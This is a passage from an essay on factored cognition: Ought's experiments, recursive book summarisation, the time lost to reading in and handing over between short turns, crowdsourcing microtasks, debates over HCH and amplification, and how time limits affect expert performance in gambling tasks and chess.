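Lowering the claim's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 changes the odds from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5. Suppose five independent remarks in different parts of the review contribute equally, so that each divides the odds by about 1.7. A rebuttal with room for only one of them lowers the probability to 47%, which leaves the judge undecided, whereas the full review would lower it to 10%.

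A somewhat higher cap would solve part of this, since a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough in some cases. In other cases, the relevant context was spread across the whole review, and a cap high enough to include all of it would barely limit the text.

Limiting rebuttals to quotes from the review also caused trouble. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but they didn't establish that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic take on history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because no quote from the review expressed it. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include claims in the expert's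 own words.

The limit also made some true claims hard to support. One review spent a long paragraph on the small humiliations a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality. Applying a 50% threshold to the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates led to the rejection of 12 true claims. Ought blamed ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind for six of the rejections, and expected larger trees to handle such evidence better. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12, so the text limit was only part of the problem.

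### When judges know too much

Ought applied the limit unevenly. Depth-1 judges saw 400 characters of quotes, while depth-2 judges assessing a main claim saw up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals. Some of the extra text was boilerplate, so the real difference was smaller. The difference favoured the deeper trees, which makes it more disappointing that they did not do clearly better.

Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree. This led to *contamination*, where a worker knows things about the task that the experimenters meant to keep out of her visible context. For example, a judge might read in one step that an activist has finished college, and an hour later get the claim about high-school activists. She would correctly reject it, but with more confidence than the page in front of her justifies. The experimenters would then credit the decomposition with a success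 that came from her memory.

A model call can start with only the text it is given, but people can't choose to forget what they have already read. Ought avoided assigning anyone to the same tree twice when it could, and no participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded their judgments if they said yes. This last measure only catches contamination that people notice, and a half-remembered quote can influence someone who isn't aware of it. Ruling out contamination would have required about 32 different people for each depth-2 tree, but Ought had a limited pool of participants and had to keep them steadily supplied with work.

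Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about entire collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented on the post, asking whether this had been the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive. The posts Ought published afterwards are mostly about forecasting and Elicit, its AI research assistant.

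### Books cut to fit a model

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, with a model doing most of the reading. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while the books averaged over 100,000 words.

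A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until a single summary remained, usually after three further rounds. Summaries of earlier text filled much of the remaining space in the window, to give the model context. Including the original text of earlier passages worked less well, because too little of it fitted.

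Labellers wrote sample summaries and chose between summaries written by the model. Wu and colleagues asked them to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. Higher up the tree, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get a good rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because the models had short context windows and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' task.

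The visible context here matched what an existing model could read, a concrete justification that Ought's limits of 200 and 400 characters lacked. The time each task took depended on the amount of text. Labellers needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and four more to summarise it. Reading a full book took them over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more.

In Wu and colleagues' project, labellers usually did all the tasks for a book's opening passages in a row. This saved some time because they remembered the earlier text, but it also meant they had seen more than the model had. Wu and colleagues did not expect this to affect their results, but they listed it among the project's mistakes because the human and the model were no longer doing the same task.

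Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the system's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these ratings too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse. They also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate pieces, because errors accumulated as the pieces were combined. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

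Some of the errors resemble the one about the activists. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn better places to split the text, but this would not prevent every error. If resentment between two characters builds through dozens of small details, each detail may be too minor for any chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme of the book.

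Longer context windows have made some of this cutting unnecessary. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of German court rulings, models such as GPT-4o read entire rulings at once, while smaller models still needed them split into passages and summarized in layers. For books that exceed the window, *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses chunks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The model either summarizes the chunks separately and merges the summaries in a tree, or revises one running summary chunk by chunk, much as Relay's players revised their shared notes.

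A longer window doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), faithfulness scores for sentences in book-length summaries ranged from 0.151 to 0.674, much lower than on short texts. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact figures are out of date.

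Whether splitting a text helps depends on which errors dominate. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by dependence between the parts, errors caused by long inputs, and errors in combining the partial answers. If the errors caused by long inputs grow more than proportionally with length, and the parts are fairly independent, a weaker model working in chunks can beat a stronger one that reads everything at once. In the cases of the activists and the dance, the parts were not independent.

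*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses something close to Stuhlmüller's pointers. The long text stays outside the model, which examines it by writing code and calls itself on snippets it selects, so no program has to fix the cuts in advance. If the activists' age seemed doubtful, the model could search the review for everything else about them. The method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the context window. With GPT-5, it beat compaction, which condenses the text to make it fit, by a median of 26% across the benchmarks at comparable cost.

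## How much of a short budget goes on reading in and handing over?

A worker with ten minutes has less than that for the task itself, because she has to read her page first and, before her turn ends, write something the next worker can use. Ought did not report how long either took. The formula below uses invented numbers and only illustrates how much that time could matter.

### Six minutes of overhead

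Let T be the time budget for one node, r the minutes a worker spends reading, and w the minutes she spends writing the handover. The time left for useful work is

u = T − r − w

A job that needs W minutes of useful work then takes W/u nodes and WT/u minutes of labour.

Suppose a job needs an hour of useful work, and each worker spends four minutes reading in and two handing over. With a 10-minute budget, each worker has four useful minutes, so the job takes 15 workers and a total of 150 minutes. With a 7-minute budget, each worker has one useful minute, so it takes 60 workers and 420 minutes.

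| Time budget (minutes) | Useful minutes per node | Nodes | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 60 | 1 | 66 |
| 36 | 30 | 2 | 72 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 96 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 150 |
| 8 | 2 | 30 | 240 |
| 7 | 1 | 60 | 420 |

Over most of this range, the size of each worker's budget has little effect on how long the job takes. Cutting it from 66 minutes to 36 adds six minutes to the whole job, but cutting it from 8 minutes to 7 adds three hours. At six minutes, reading in and handing over take up the entire budget, so no work gets done.

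A curve of this shape would fit Shlegeris's intuition that a relay is impossible in ten-second pieces and much easier in two-week pieces. He also guesses that a relay could build a web application's front end in less than twice the usual time. With ten-minute turns, this is true only if reading and handover together take less than five minutes of each turn.

By the same formula, Mosaic's slowdown of roughly twelve times would mean that 7.5 seconds of each 90-second turn were useful. Overhead was probably not the only cause, since a badly worded subquestion can waste a whole branch no matter how fast people read.

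### When the notes keep growing

So far r has stayed at four minutes, but in a relay each worker usually adds to the notes. Suppose every handover adds half a minute of reading. With a 10-minute budget, the first worker has four useful minutes, the second has three and a half, and the eighth has half a minute. The ninth reads for eight minutes and writes for two, which leaves no time for useful work. The total is therefore 18 useful minutes, and a job that needs 60 can't be finished by adding more workers.

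If g is the extra reading per handover and u₁ the first worker's useful time, the chain stalls after about

u₁²/2g + u₁/2

minutes of useful work. Because u₁ is squared, a longer turn helps a great deal. Doubling the budget to 20 minutes raises the ceiling from 18 minutes to 203, and five workers can finish the hour-long job. To finish it in 10-minute turns, the workers would have to keep the growth to about eight seconds per handover, which is enough time to read some thirty words.

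The Relay player who spent his whole turn reading a ten-page document had reached this point. He had no time left to rewrite it, so the next player would have faced the same ten pages. Workers need to start shortening the notes while they still have time to do it. If every fourth worker in the example does nothing but read the notes and cut them back to four minutes' reading, the job still finishes, though slowly, in 22 turns, or 220 minutes. Each of these workers needs five and a half minutes to read the notes and has four and a half left to shorten them.

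One reader of Ought's account of Relay proposed explicitly instructing every Nth player to organise the notes. The reader expected that, without instructions, players would try to make progress on the code, get frustrated, and turn to the notes too late. The players had already written a similar rule into at least one of their documents.

Self-contained subtasks avoid most of the reading. The player who wrote a fast test for prime numbers needed a sentence or two of instructions and none of the history. If reading the instructions and handing back the result take a minute each, eight of every ten minutes go to useful work, and an hour's work takes about 75 minutes. More importantly, the reading time r no longer grows, because nobody reads the full record.

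Somebody still has to write the subtasks. Eight descriptions at two minutes each would add only 16 minutes if the author already knew how to divide the job, but working that out may require an understanding that nobody can acquire in ten minutes. After watching the relays, Goldhaber advised deciding first what each subtask should return to the person who asked for it. A stranger given the subtask "Write a function that takes a number and returns true if it is prime" can tell when she has finished. Finding a bug is harder to specify this way.

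### What small tasks cost in crowdsourcing

Companies and researchers who hire many people online often divide the work into *microtasks*, small jobs that each worker can do independently. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared microtasks with *macrotasks*, the same work left whole. Each of the 110 participants did one of three kinds of work.

Each participant did one task in a whole form and a split form, with and without interruptions, in random order. Forty-two people added up a ten-item receipt. They saw all the items and entered a total in the whole form, and added one item at a time to a running total in the split form. Another 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, dragging the lines into order in the whole form and comparing two at a time in the split form. The other 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of Aesop's fables, from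 one recording in the whole form and from five clips cut at natural pauses in the split form.

Splitting made the arithmetic and the sorting significantly slower. The receipt arithmetic took 55 seconds when whole. Cheng and colleagues report that splitting it added about 42 seconds, although the estimate from their fitted statistical model is closer to 19. The overhead is therefore only two to four seconds per item. Transcription did not become significantly slower. Cheng and colleagues suspected that people given the whole recording were already dividing it themselves, since they started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times.

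People also made fewer errors with the split versions. In the fitted model, the share of wrong receipt totals falls from 10% to 5%. On average, 77% of participants said the split version was easier. One explanation Cheng and colleagues offer is that the extra steps moved some of the mental work onto the screen.

If that is right, the formula above overstates the loss from handovers, because some of w is useful work. A running total has to be passed on, but it is also part of the addition. Likewise, a Relay player who writes out a plan for the next person may notice a flaw in it.

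Eight times during a task, participants had to solve a small sum on the screen before continuing. These interruptions slowed people down on the whole receipt, even after subtracting the time spent on the sums, but made little difference when the receipt came one item at a time. This bears on reading in, because a person with the whole receipt has to find her place again after each interruption, which isn't necessary when she sees one item at a time. However, the evidence for a general difference between the formats was weak (p < 0.10).

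The conditions were very favourable. Each worker did every piece of a task in a row, so nobody had to work out what a stranger had been trying to do. The researchers had already decided how to split the tasks, and even transcription, the longest of the three, took only about three minutes. The experiment therefore measured how much time splitting adds when reading in takes almost none. Cheng and colleagues cautioned that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along, and that splitting might not help with sorting only three lines, which people can hold in their heads.

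*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, also associates simpler tasks with longer total times and better results. It cites Cheng and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. It also cites separate work from 2011, in which Rogstadius and colleagues found that accuracy typically falls as tasks become more complex.

### Paying to read in only once

Workers spend some of their reading-in time learning what kind of job they have been given, and a worker who does several similar jobs doesn't have to learn this each time. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, found that people completed simple writing microtasks faster when the previous one was of the same type. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) recommends sometimes giving one worker a few subtasks together to reduce context switching.

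In an experiment on decomposition, this saving conflicts with the rule against hidden memory if the nodes come from the same tree. An organiser could avoid the conflict by giving a worker six similar nodes from six different trees. She would get quicker at judging whether a quote supports a claim, for instance, without learning anything about any film beyond what is on her page.

Each person also has to spend time once learning to use the system itself. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020) describes a company project in which six crowd workers programmed in microtasks. In a questionnaire a week after the project ended, they mostly agreed that working this way reduced the time they needed to get started. But much of that time went on understanding the workflow and setting up the tools, and one worker said in an interview that the rules and working methods took time to learn.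 This evidence is six workers' opinions, not a measurement, but learning time of this kind would take up a large share of volunteers' time in Relay, where they took fewer than three turns each on average. Someone who spends half an hour learning the system and then plays three ten-minute turns has spent half her time on preparation.

### When a job leaves the expected path

*Calendar.help* (2017) gives timings from a working service that scheduled meetings with the help of human workers. Workers handled ordinary requests through microtasks. Requests that became too complicated for microtasks went to a worker as macrotasks. Requests that needed only microtasks averaged 2.6 minutes of work in total, while those that also needed a macrotask averaged 19.3 minutes, about 16 of them on the macrotask.

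Handovers probably don't explain the whole difference. The requests that needed macrotasks took longer even in their microtask stages, 3.4 minutes against 2.6, which suggests they were harder from the start. To shorten the reading, the software filled in some fields on the macrotask worker's screen with what earlier workers had extracted. That works for dates and names, which are predictably relevant, but a form designed in advance has no field for why two people keep rejecting each other's suggestions. Attendees could not agree on a time in 27% of escalations, and 32% involved several unexpected emails from an attendee.

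The microtasks took little time partly because their designers had broken the work down once for thousands of similar meetings, whereas Ought's workers had to break down each question afresh.

### A long document from small contributions

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur, comes closer to what Ought had in mind. Wikipedia and other existing ways of combining many people's work into a coherent whole relied on a few people who kept the whole in mind, which Hahn and colleagues saw as a bottleneck. They built a prototype that gathered and combined information on a topic entirely through small contributions from people who each saw only part of the result, while the software supplied the overall structure.

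Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the team worked, said the system answered questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Its output reportedly compared well with the top web sources on the same topics. Bosch, Kim's employer, planned to extend the system to diagnostic and repair services.

This is good evidence that no single worker needs to keep the whole document in mind, but weaker evidence about hard thinking. Advice on unblocking a drain is already on the web in usable pieces, and somebody who finds a tip about plungers doesn't need to understand the tip about chemicals. Any contributor could also read the relevant page within minutes, so the topic did as much as the software to keep r small.

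### Can short pieces replace long learning?

General relativity is a much harder case, because people normally have to study for years before they can contribute anything. In the exchange on HCH, paulfchristiano guessed that a tree of people with a day each might work up to general relativity without knowing any calculus at the start. cousin_it objected that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. If fluency is necessary, r is larger than T at every node that uses calculus.

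cousin_it also asked for a description of a typical day at each level of the tree. This was the right thing to ask, since such a description would show how much of the day is left after reading, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a similar worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He understood the proposal to amplify only abilities that a person can show within a day. He added in passing that workers who can exchange only text, without illustrations, would be worse at producing textbooks readable in a day. Even a good textbook of that length would not be enough, because someone who needs the whole day to read it has no time left to use it.

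A commenter on Yudkowsky's post drew an analogy from a short story about alchemists. Each generation of alchemists spends years learning what earlier ones discovered, and makes progress only in the years that remain. Later generations get further if earlier ones condense their knowledge, but a lifetime still limits what any alchemist can think. The commenter expected the problem to become far worse if "thought-lifespans" shrank from about 30 years to about 30 minutes. But with about a week each, scientists might absorb everything important in a day or two and spend the rest of the week adding to it.

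By the formula, spending a day or two of a seven-day week on reading slows the work by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, if the handover is quick. The "day or two" is the weak point. The commenter offered it with a question mark, and it has to be enough time to absorb what the commenter described as perhaps decades or centuries of reasoning by other parts of the tree. Another participant could easily imagine a scientist spending her week digesting everything so far and then vanishing, and her replacement doing the same, which is the same stalled chain as before with weeks instead of minutes.

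A defender of amplification replied that no single person has to absorb the knowledge. Suppose a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker can handle A and another B, and they can pass the theory around without either understanding all of it. On calculus, the defender argued that anything people can write down formally can be distributed in this way. Intuition mainly helps an expert reach the same results faster than by following the formal rules, and a large tree doesn't need that speed.

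This reply seems right about applying calculus, because a worker with a table of rules can differentiate x³ in a minute without being fluent. It is less convincing about recognizing that a problem calls for calculus, or noticing that a derivation has gone in an unhelpful direction. Workers could search through every legal step and evaluate the results, but the defender acknowledged the danger that such a search may find a proposal that fools the people evaluating it.

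The participant with the stalled scientists gave one example of work that is easy to hand over and one of work that is hard to hand over. The *simplex algorithm*, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers. A worker can update the table once and give it to a stranger, who doesn't need to know about earlier steps. But someone searching through possible moves in a game may learn from one line of play what to look for in another. If separate workers explore the two lines, the second worker doesn't get that benefit. The defender answered that the second worker can ask for the first line to be explored again as a subquestion. That repeats a lot of work, but amplification never has to run the whole tree at once, because each round of distillation replaces most of it with a trained model.

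People also acquire knowledge by practice that they cannot write down. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance because she has seen hundreds of cases, and no series of short questions will get that experience out of her. The defender conceded that a tree of people could recover such a skill only by learning it again from the data. On this view, the important question was whether a tree of people who had never trained for the task could find a good way to learn it.

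### More people or more time?

In a later online discussion, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract and can't write a good one today, but could after studying the relevant law for a year. Shah suggested that iterated amplification might provide the benefits of that year. John Wentworth, another researcher, asked how it would do so, since he understood HCH to add people without giving any of them more time.

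Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He restated the hope as being that an enormous team of copies of the business owner, 2¹⁰⁰ in his example, could draft the contract as well as an owner who was already an expert. Ajeya Cotra, whose post they were discussing, defended the intuition with the example of a house search. A person with enough time could check safety, walkability, prices and so on for every neighbourhood in every city she would consider. With many copies of herself, she could have each one check a single feature of a single neighbourhood, while others combined the reports and compared neighbourhoods in pairs. Wentworth remarked that this assumes the problem can be factored, and Cotra agreed.

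Christiano said that HCH would be like a person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether all would go well. Shah didn't think the equivalence had to be literally true, because the safety argument only needs a team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found Shah's version more sensible. He thought that describing HCH as a person thinking for a long time implied a structural similarity that doesn't exist, and he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy.

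Choosing a house and reviewing a contract take different kinds of long thinking. If there are 200 cities with 24 neighbourhoods each, and 24 features to check, the house search takes 115,200 checks. At ten minutes each, they would take one person more than nine working years, but each check is self-contained, so the last is no harder to understand than the first. With the contract, the long thinking builds understanding. After a year of legal study, a person can see that a clause about late delivery undermines one about liability, which she would have missed at the start. A tree of workers with a few minutes each could match her only if one of them thought to ask whether those two clauses conflict, or if together they checked every pair of clauses and every relevant rule.

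The crowdsourcing results all concern work closer to the house search than to the contract. People can already add prices, compare lines of numbers and look up how to clear a drain, so the researchers could save time on reading without asking anyone to learn a subject. A fairer test of the contract case would be to give people who don't know the law an hour each and see whether longer chains or larger trees ever produce a contract that a lawyer would accept.

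## What does a short time limit take away from a person?

Even if reading in and handing over took no time, a person would get less done in ten minutes than in an hour. A hurried mathematician might answer like a weaker mathematician, or like the same mathematician with some steps left out. Evidence from experimental psychology mostly favours the second description.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

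In most tasks, people make more mistakes when they answer faster. Psychologists call this the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. If they make people answer similar questions after different delays and plot accuracy against time, the curve typically stays at the level of guessing for a moment, climbs steeply, then flattens. A common formula for it is

A(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)), for t > δ

where A is how far accuracy has risen above guessing after time t. The curve starts to rise at δ, τ sets how slowly it climbs, and λ is the ceiling it would reach with unlimited time.

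A time limit fixes t but doesn't change the person's curve of score against time. Someone who knows less has a different curve, with a lower ceiling or a slower climb. The two people can still get the same score at one particular limit. For example, an expert with a ceiling of 90 points who is stopped halfway up scores 45, and so does a novice who has already reached her ceiling of 45, but only the expert would score higher with more time.

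People often change what they do when time is short, but the formula assumes that they do the same thing at every speed and only get less of it done.

### Fifteen seconds to choose a gamble

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, first used a computer simulation to find out which methods of choosing still work well under a time limit. For someone choosing between flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, the most thorough of their ten rules is to multiply each feature's value by its importance, add up the products for each flat, and pick the highest total. A cruder rule, *elimination by aspects*, is to drop every flat that falls below a cutoff on the most important feature, then do the same with the next feature until one flat remains.

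Payne and his co-authors counted the elementary steps in each rule, such as reading a number or comparing two. They imitated time pressure by stopping the rules after 50, 100 or 150 steps. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 meant a random choice and 1 meant the choice the thorough rule makes when it can finish.

The thorough rule needed 28 steps on average for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest. With a limit of 50 steps, its accuracy fell to about 0.2 in one of the four settings tested. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and in three of the four settings it was the most accurate rule under this limit. Someone in a hurry can therefore do better with a crude rule than with a thorough one they can't finish. When time runs out, a person using the thorough rule may have examined some flats completely and others not at all, while a person using elimination has usually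 looked at least briefly at all of them.

To see whether people switch, Payne and colleagues had 16 students choose between sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. Twenty boxes on a screen hid the payoffs and probabilities. A box stayed open only while the cursor was on it, so the software could record what the students looked at and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half within 15 seconds. In a second experiment, ten students did the same with a limit of 25 seconds instead of 15.

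| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total seconds looking | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students looked at each box more briefly and perhaps concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome (p = 0.067), but they searched in much the same pattern as before. With 15 seconds, the shift toward that outcome was clearer, and the search pattern changed. The students spread their time less evenly over the outcomes and tended more to compare all four gambles on one outcome before moving to the next. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first speed up, then drop less important information, and finally switch to another method.

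This order is a hypothesis drawn from two small groups, and one of the two signs of a switch just missed the usual threshold for significance. The order also doesn't show which response saves the most time. Even with 25 seconds, the students cut their time per box by only 14% but opened 38% fewer boxes. Since there were only 20 boxes, 37 openings must have included many second looks. With 23 openings, the students could take very few second looks, and with 16.7, they left at least three boxes shut on average. They seem to have stopped rereading first, and then left some boxes unread.

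The students changed methods more because of the gambles than because of the time limit. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they relied more on comparing the gambles outcome by outcome, with or without a time limit. On a scale from −1 to +1, this difference between gambles moved their search pattern by 0.25, while the 15-second limit moved it by 0.06. Switching methods therefore looks more like good sense than reduced ability.

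The 15-second limit lowered accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48 overall, but almost all of the loss came in the first 20 choices. In the last 20, the students did about as well with the limit as without it. They opened about as many boxes under the limit as before, so they had apparently learned to use them better. Alternatively, some students may have remembered the problems. Every set of gambles appeared twice, once with the limit and once without, in random order, so about three-quarters of the problems in the second half were repeats.

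Lieder (2018) also found in *Beyond bounded rationality* that people gradually learn which shortcuts best balance speed and accuracy. Most of Relay's volunteers took too few turns to learn this.

People adapt less well when different features of a problem call for different adjustments. The experiments in *When time is money* put people under time pressure in which delay itself had a cost. Participants whose goal was accuracy earned a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort. Mosaic's workers were in a similar position because their turns used up the tree's time, so a worker who took great care over her own page could make the final answer worse.

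### Chess at five minutes a game

Choosing between gambles takes little special knowledge, so these experiments can't show what happens to an expert's knowledge when she has to hurry. Chess is a better test because players have ratings based on past results and play both slow and fast games.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) analysed three samples of blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. In a 40-move game, that is seven or eight seconds per move, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns also expected fast play to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, though less so at higher levels, and the data supported this.

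Burns reasoned that blitz chess gives players little time to search through possible moves, so their results must depend mostly on fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes that players have so little time to search, and argues that stronger players also calculate more accurately. The two accounts explain chess skill differently, but in both, stronger players remain stronger under a short time limit.

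However, a high correlation doesn't show how much worse everyone plays, because the players' order would stay the same if speed lowered every rating by the same number of points. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, measured the loss directly by comparing the same 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The players averaged about three minutes per move in slow games and less than 30 seconds in rapid ones. A chess program searched for blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

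The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In 40-move games, that is one blunder every five slow games and one every three or four rapid games. Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that cutting the time to a sixth had increased blunders by only 36.5%, and that the increase should have been larger if skill depended mainly on search.

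Gobet's argument is reasonable, but counting blunders probably understates how much a short time limit harms play. He points out that the program catches little besides gross tactical mistakes, while top players arguably lose more games through accumulated small errors. He also notes that nobody had reported how often weaker players blunder. Without that figure, we can't say what strength of player a hurried grandmaster resembles.

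Gobet and Herbert Simon tried to answer this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996). They studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played between four and eight members of a national team at once, which left him little time for each move. Gobet's reply, which adds four more matches, gives a median performance rating of 2682. Gobet and Simon called the loss of playing strength slight. By their original figures it was about 100 points, enough to drop him to around tenth in the world. That is a serious loss for Kasparov, but he would still have beaten almost everyone.

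The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot made an older and more striking comparison. He wrote that the world chess champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Small differences in skill are less likely than large ones to hold when the time limit changes. According to ChessBase's *Is Gukesh calculating too much*, only five players were in the top ten of the slow, rapid and blitz ratings in February 2026. In a ten-minute turn, someone who knows number theory will probably keep her advantage over someone who doesn't, but the better of two programmers with similar ability might do worse than the other.

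Hurrying can still keep an expert from using some of what she knows. In the theory Gobet defends, a chess player recognises patterns in the positions she imagines as well as in the one on the board. If she has no time to imagine the position three moves ahead, she can't recognise a familiar trap in it, even one she would see at once on a real board.

### When does a limit bind?

In the trade-off formula, a time limit has almost no effect if it falls where the curve is already flat. Suppose a programmer needs one minute to understand a request for a short function (δ), and τ is two minutes. She would reach 99% of her ceiling in ten minutes, and another ten minutes would add about one percentage point. One Relay player wrote a fast test for prime numbers, which may have been a task of this kind.

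A reading question is different because the curve can't rise much until the worker has read the text. At the reading pace of the labellers in OpenAI's book project, someone in Mosaic would read about 270 words in 90 seconds, perhaps half of an exam passage, and would have no time left to think about it. Anyone who needed the whole passage ran out of time before they could start useful work.

Results from chess also hint that the task matters more than the time limit. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports a study in which time pressure had almost no effect on errors unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered more than the time or the player's skill. This is hard to reconcile with Chabris and Hearst's results, in which grandmasters blundered more with less time, even when they had nearly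 30 seconds per move. One possible explanation is that grandmasters benefit more than other players from a second or third minute.

A time limit can also do harm by making people nervous. A worker who keeps glancing at a countdown has less attention for the question, and she may settle for her first idea while there is still time to find a better one. The students choosing gambles watched a clock gradually disappear from the screen, so their early losses could reflect nerves as well as missing information. They later improved without seeing more information, which fits this explanation. The frantic work in Mosaic probably reflected both nerves and missing information too.

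An experimenter who wants to restrict search without adding stress could set the limit in steps instead of seconds, as Payne and colleagues did in their simulation. For example, a worker might be allowed to open five passages and spend as long as she liked on them. She would still have to choose which passages to open, but she wouldn't have to rush.

### Working memory and the scratchpad

People can keep only a few things in mind at once while they work. Estimates of this *working memory* vary, but many are around four unrelated items. These fade within seconds unless the person keeps repeating them. Comparing the four gambles thoroughly takes 16 multiplications, and each number vanished when its box closed. This is probably one reason students without a time limit reopened so many boxes.

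A scratchpad reduces the load on memory. Someone multiplying 351 by 5019 can write down the first partial product, 1,505,700, and forget it while she works out the next. But writing takes time, and in a 90-second turn she may try to hold the number in her head instead. The time limit can then also cause memory errors, which a longer turn would prevent without improving her arithmetic.

Knowledge helps with the problem too. Strong chess players can recall a position almost perfectly after a brief look, because they see a few familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees two dozen separate ones. Chabris and Hearst also examined rapid games that grandmasters played blindfold, without seeing the board. The grandmasters made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, which was not reliably more than in ordinary rapid games. Gobet cautions that they may have played more carefully without a board. Still,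 they could largely do without seeing the board, which most people would need. A Relay player who opens a stranger's half-finished program needs good notes because it contains few familiar groups to rely on.

### A programmer with ten minutes

A short time limit does not take away what a person already knows. A Relay player who joined the chain on Pandigital Step Numbers, where one wrong line survived 41 players, could still read the instructions. She knew how a loop works, and she knew without working it out that a number starting with 9 contains a 9. She had learned all this years earlier, so a laboratory that wants a worker without such knowledge has to choose a different person.

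She didn't have time to try a second approach, run the smallest case as a check, or get to know the program. Checking seems especially likely to be skipped, because a person can still hand over an answer without it. The Psychologist warns that chess players who follow their intuition without double-checking may overlook a tactical blow. It also describes players who, after an unexpected move, keep thinking with a picture of the game that is one move out of date. A Relay player could make the same mistake by trusting notes about code that somebody has since changed.

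More workers can make up for some of this. Three people can try three approaches, and a fourth can spend her whole turn testing the smallest case. Lost learning is harder to make up for, as with the business owner who needed a year of studying law to write a good contract.

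## Does a ten-minute human resemble a weak model?

A person gets less done in ten minutes than in an hour, much as a weak model gets less done than a strong one. If time-limited people and weak models failed on the same tasks for the same reasons, an experimenter could imitate a model of any strength by choosing the right time limit.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) gives the idea serious support by proposing to rate AI systems in human time. It uses a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often treat as a single threshold. A system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects, a 1-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles, and a 1-month AGI at writing large software applications. In 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems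 were 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs.

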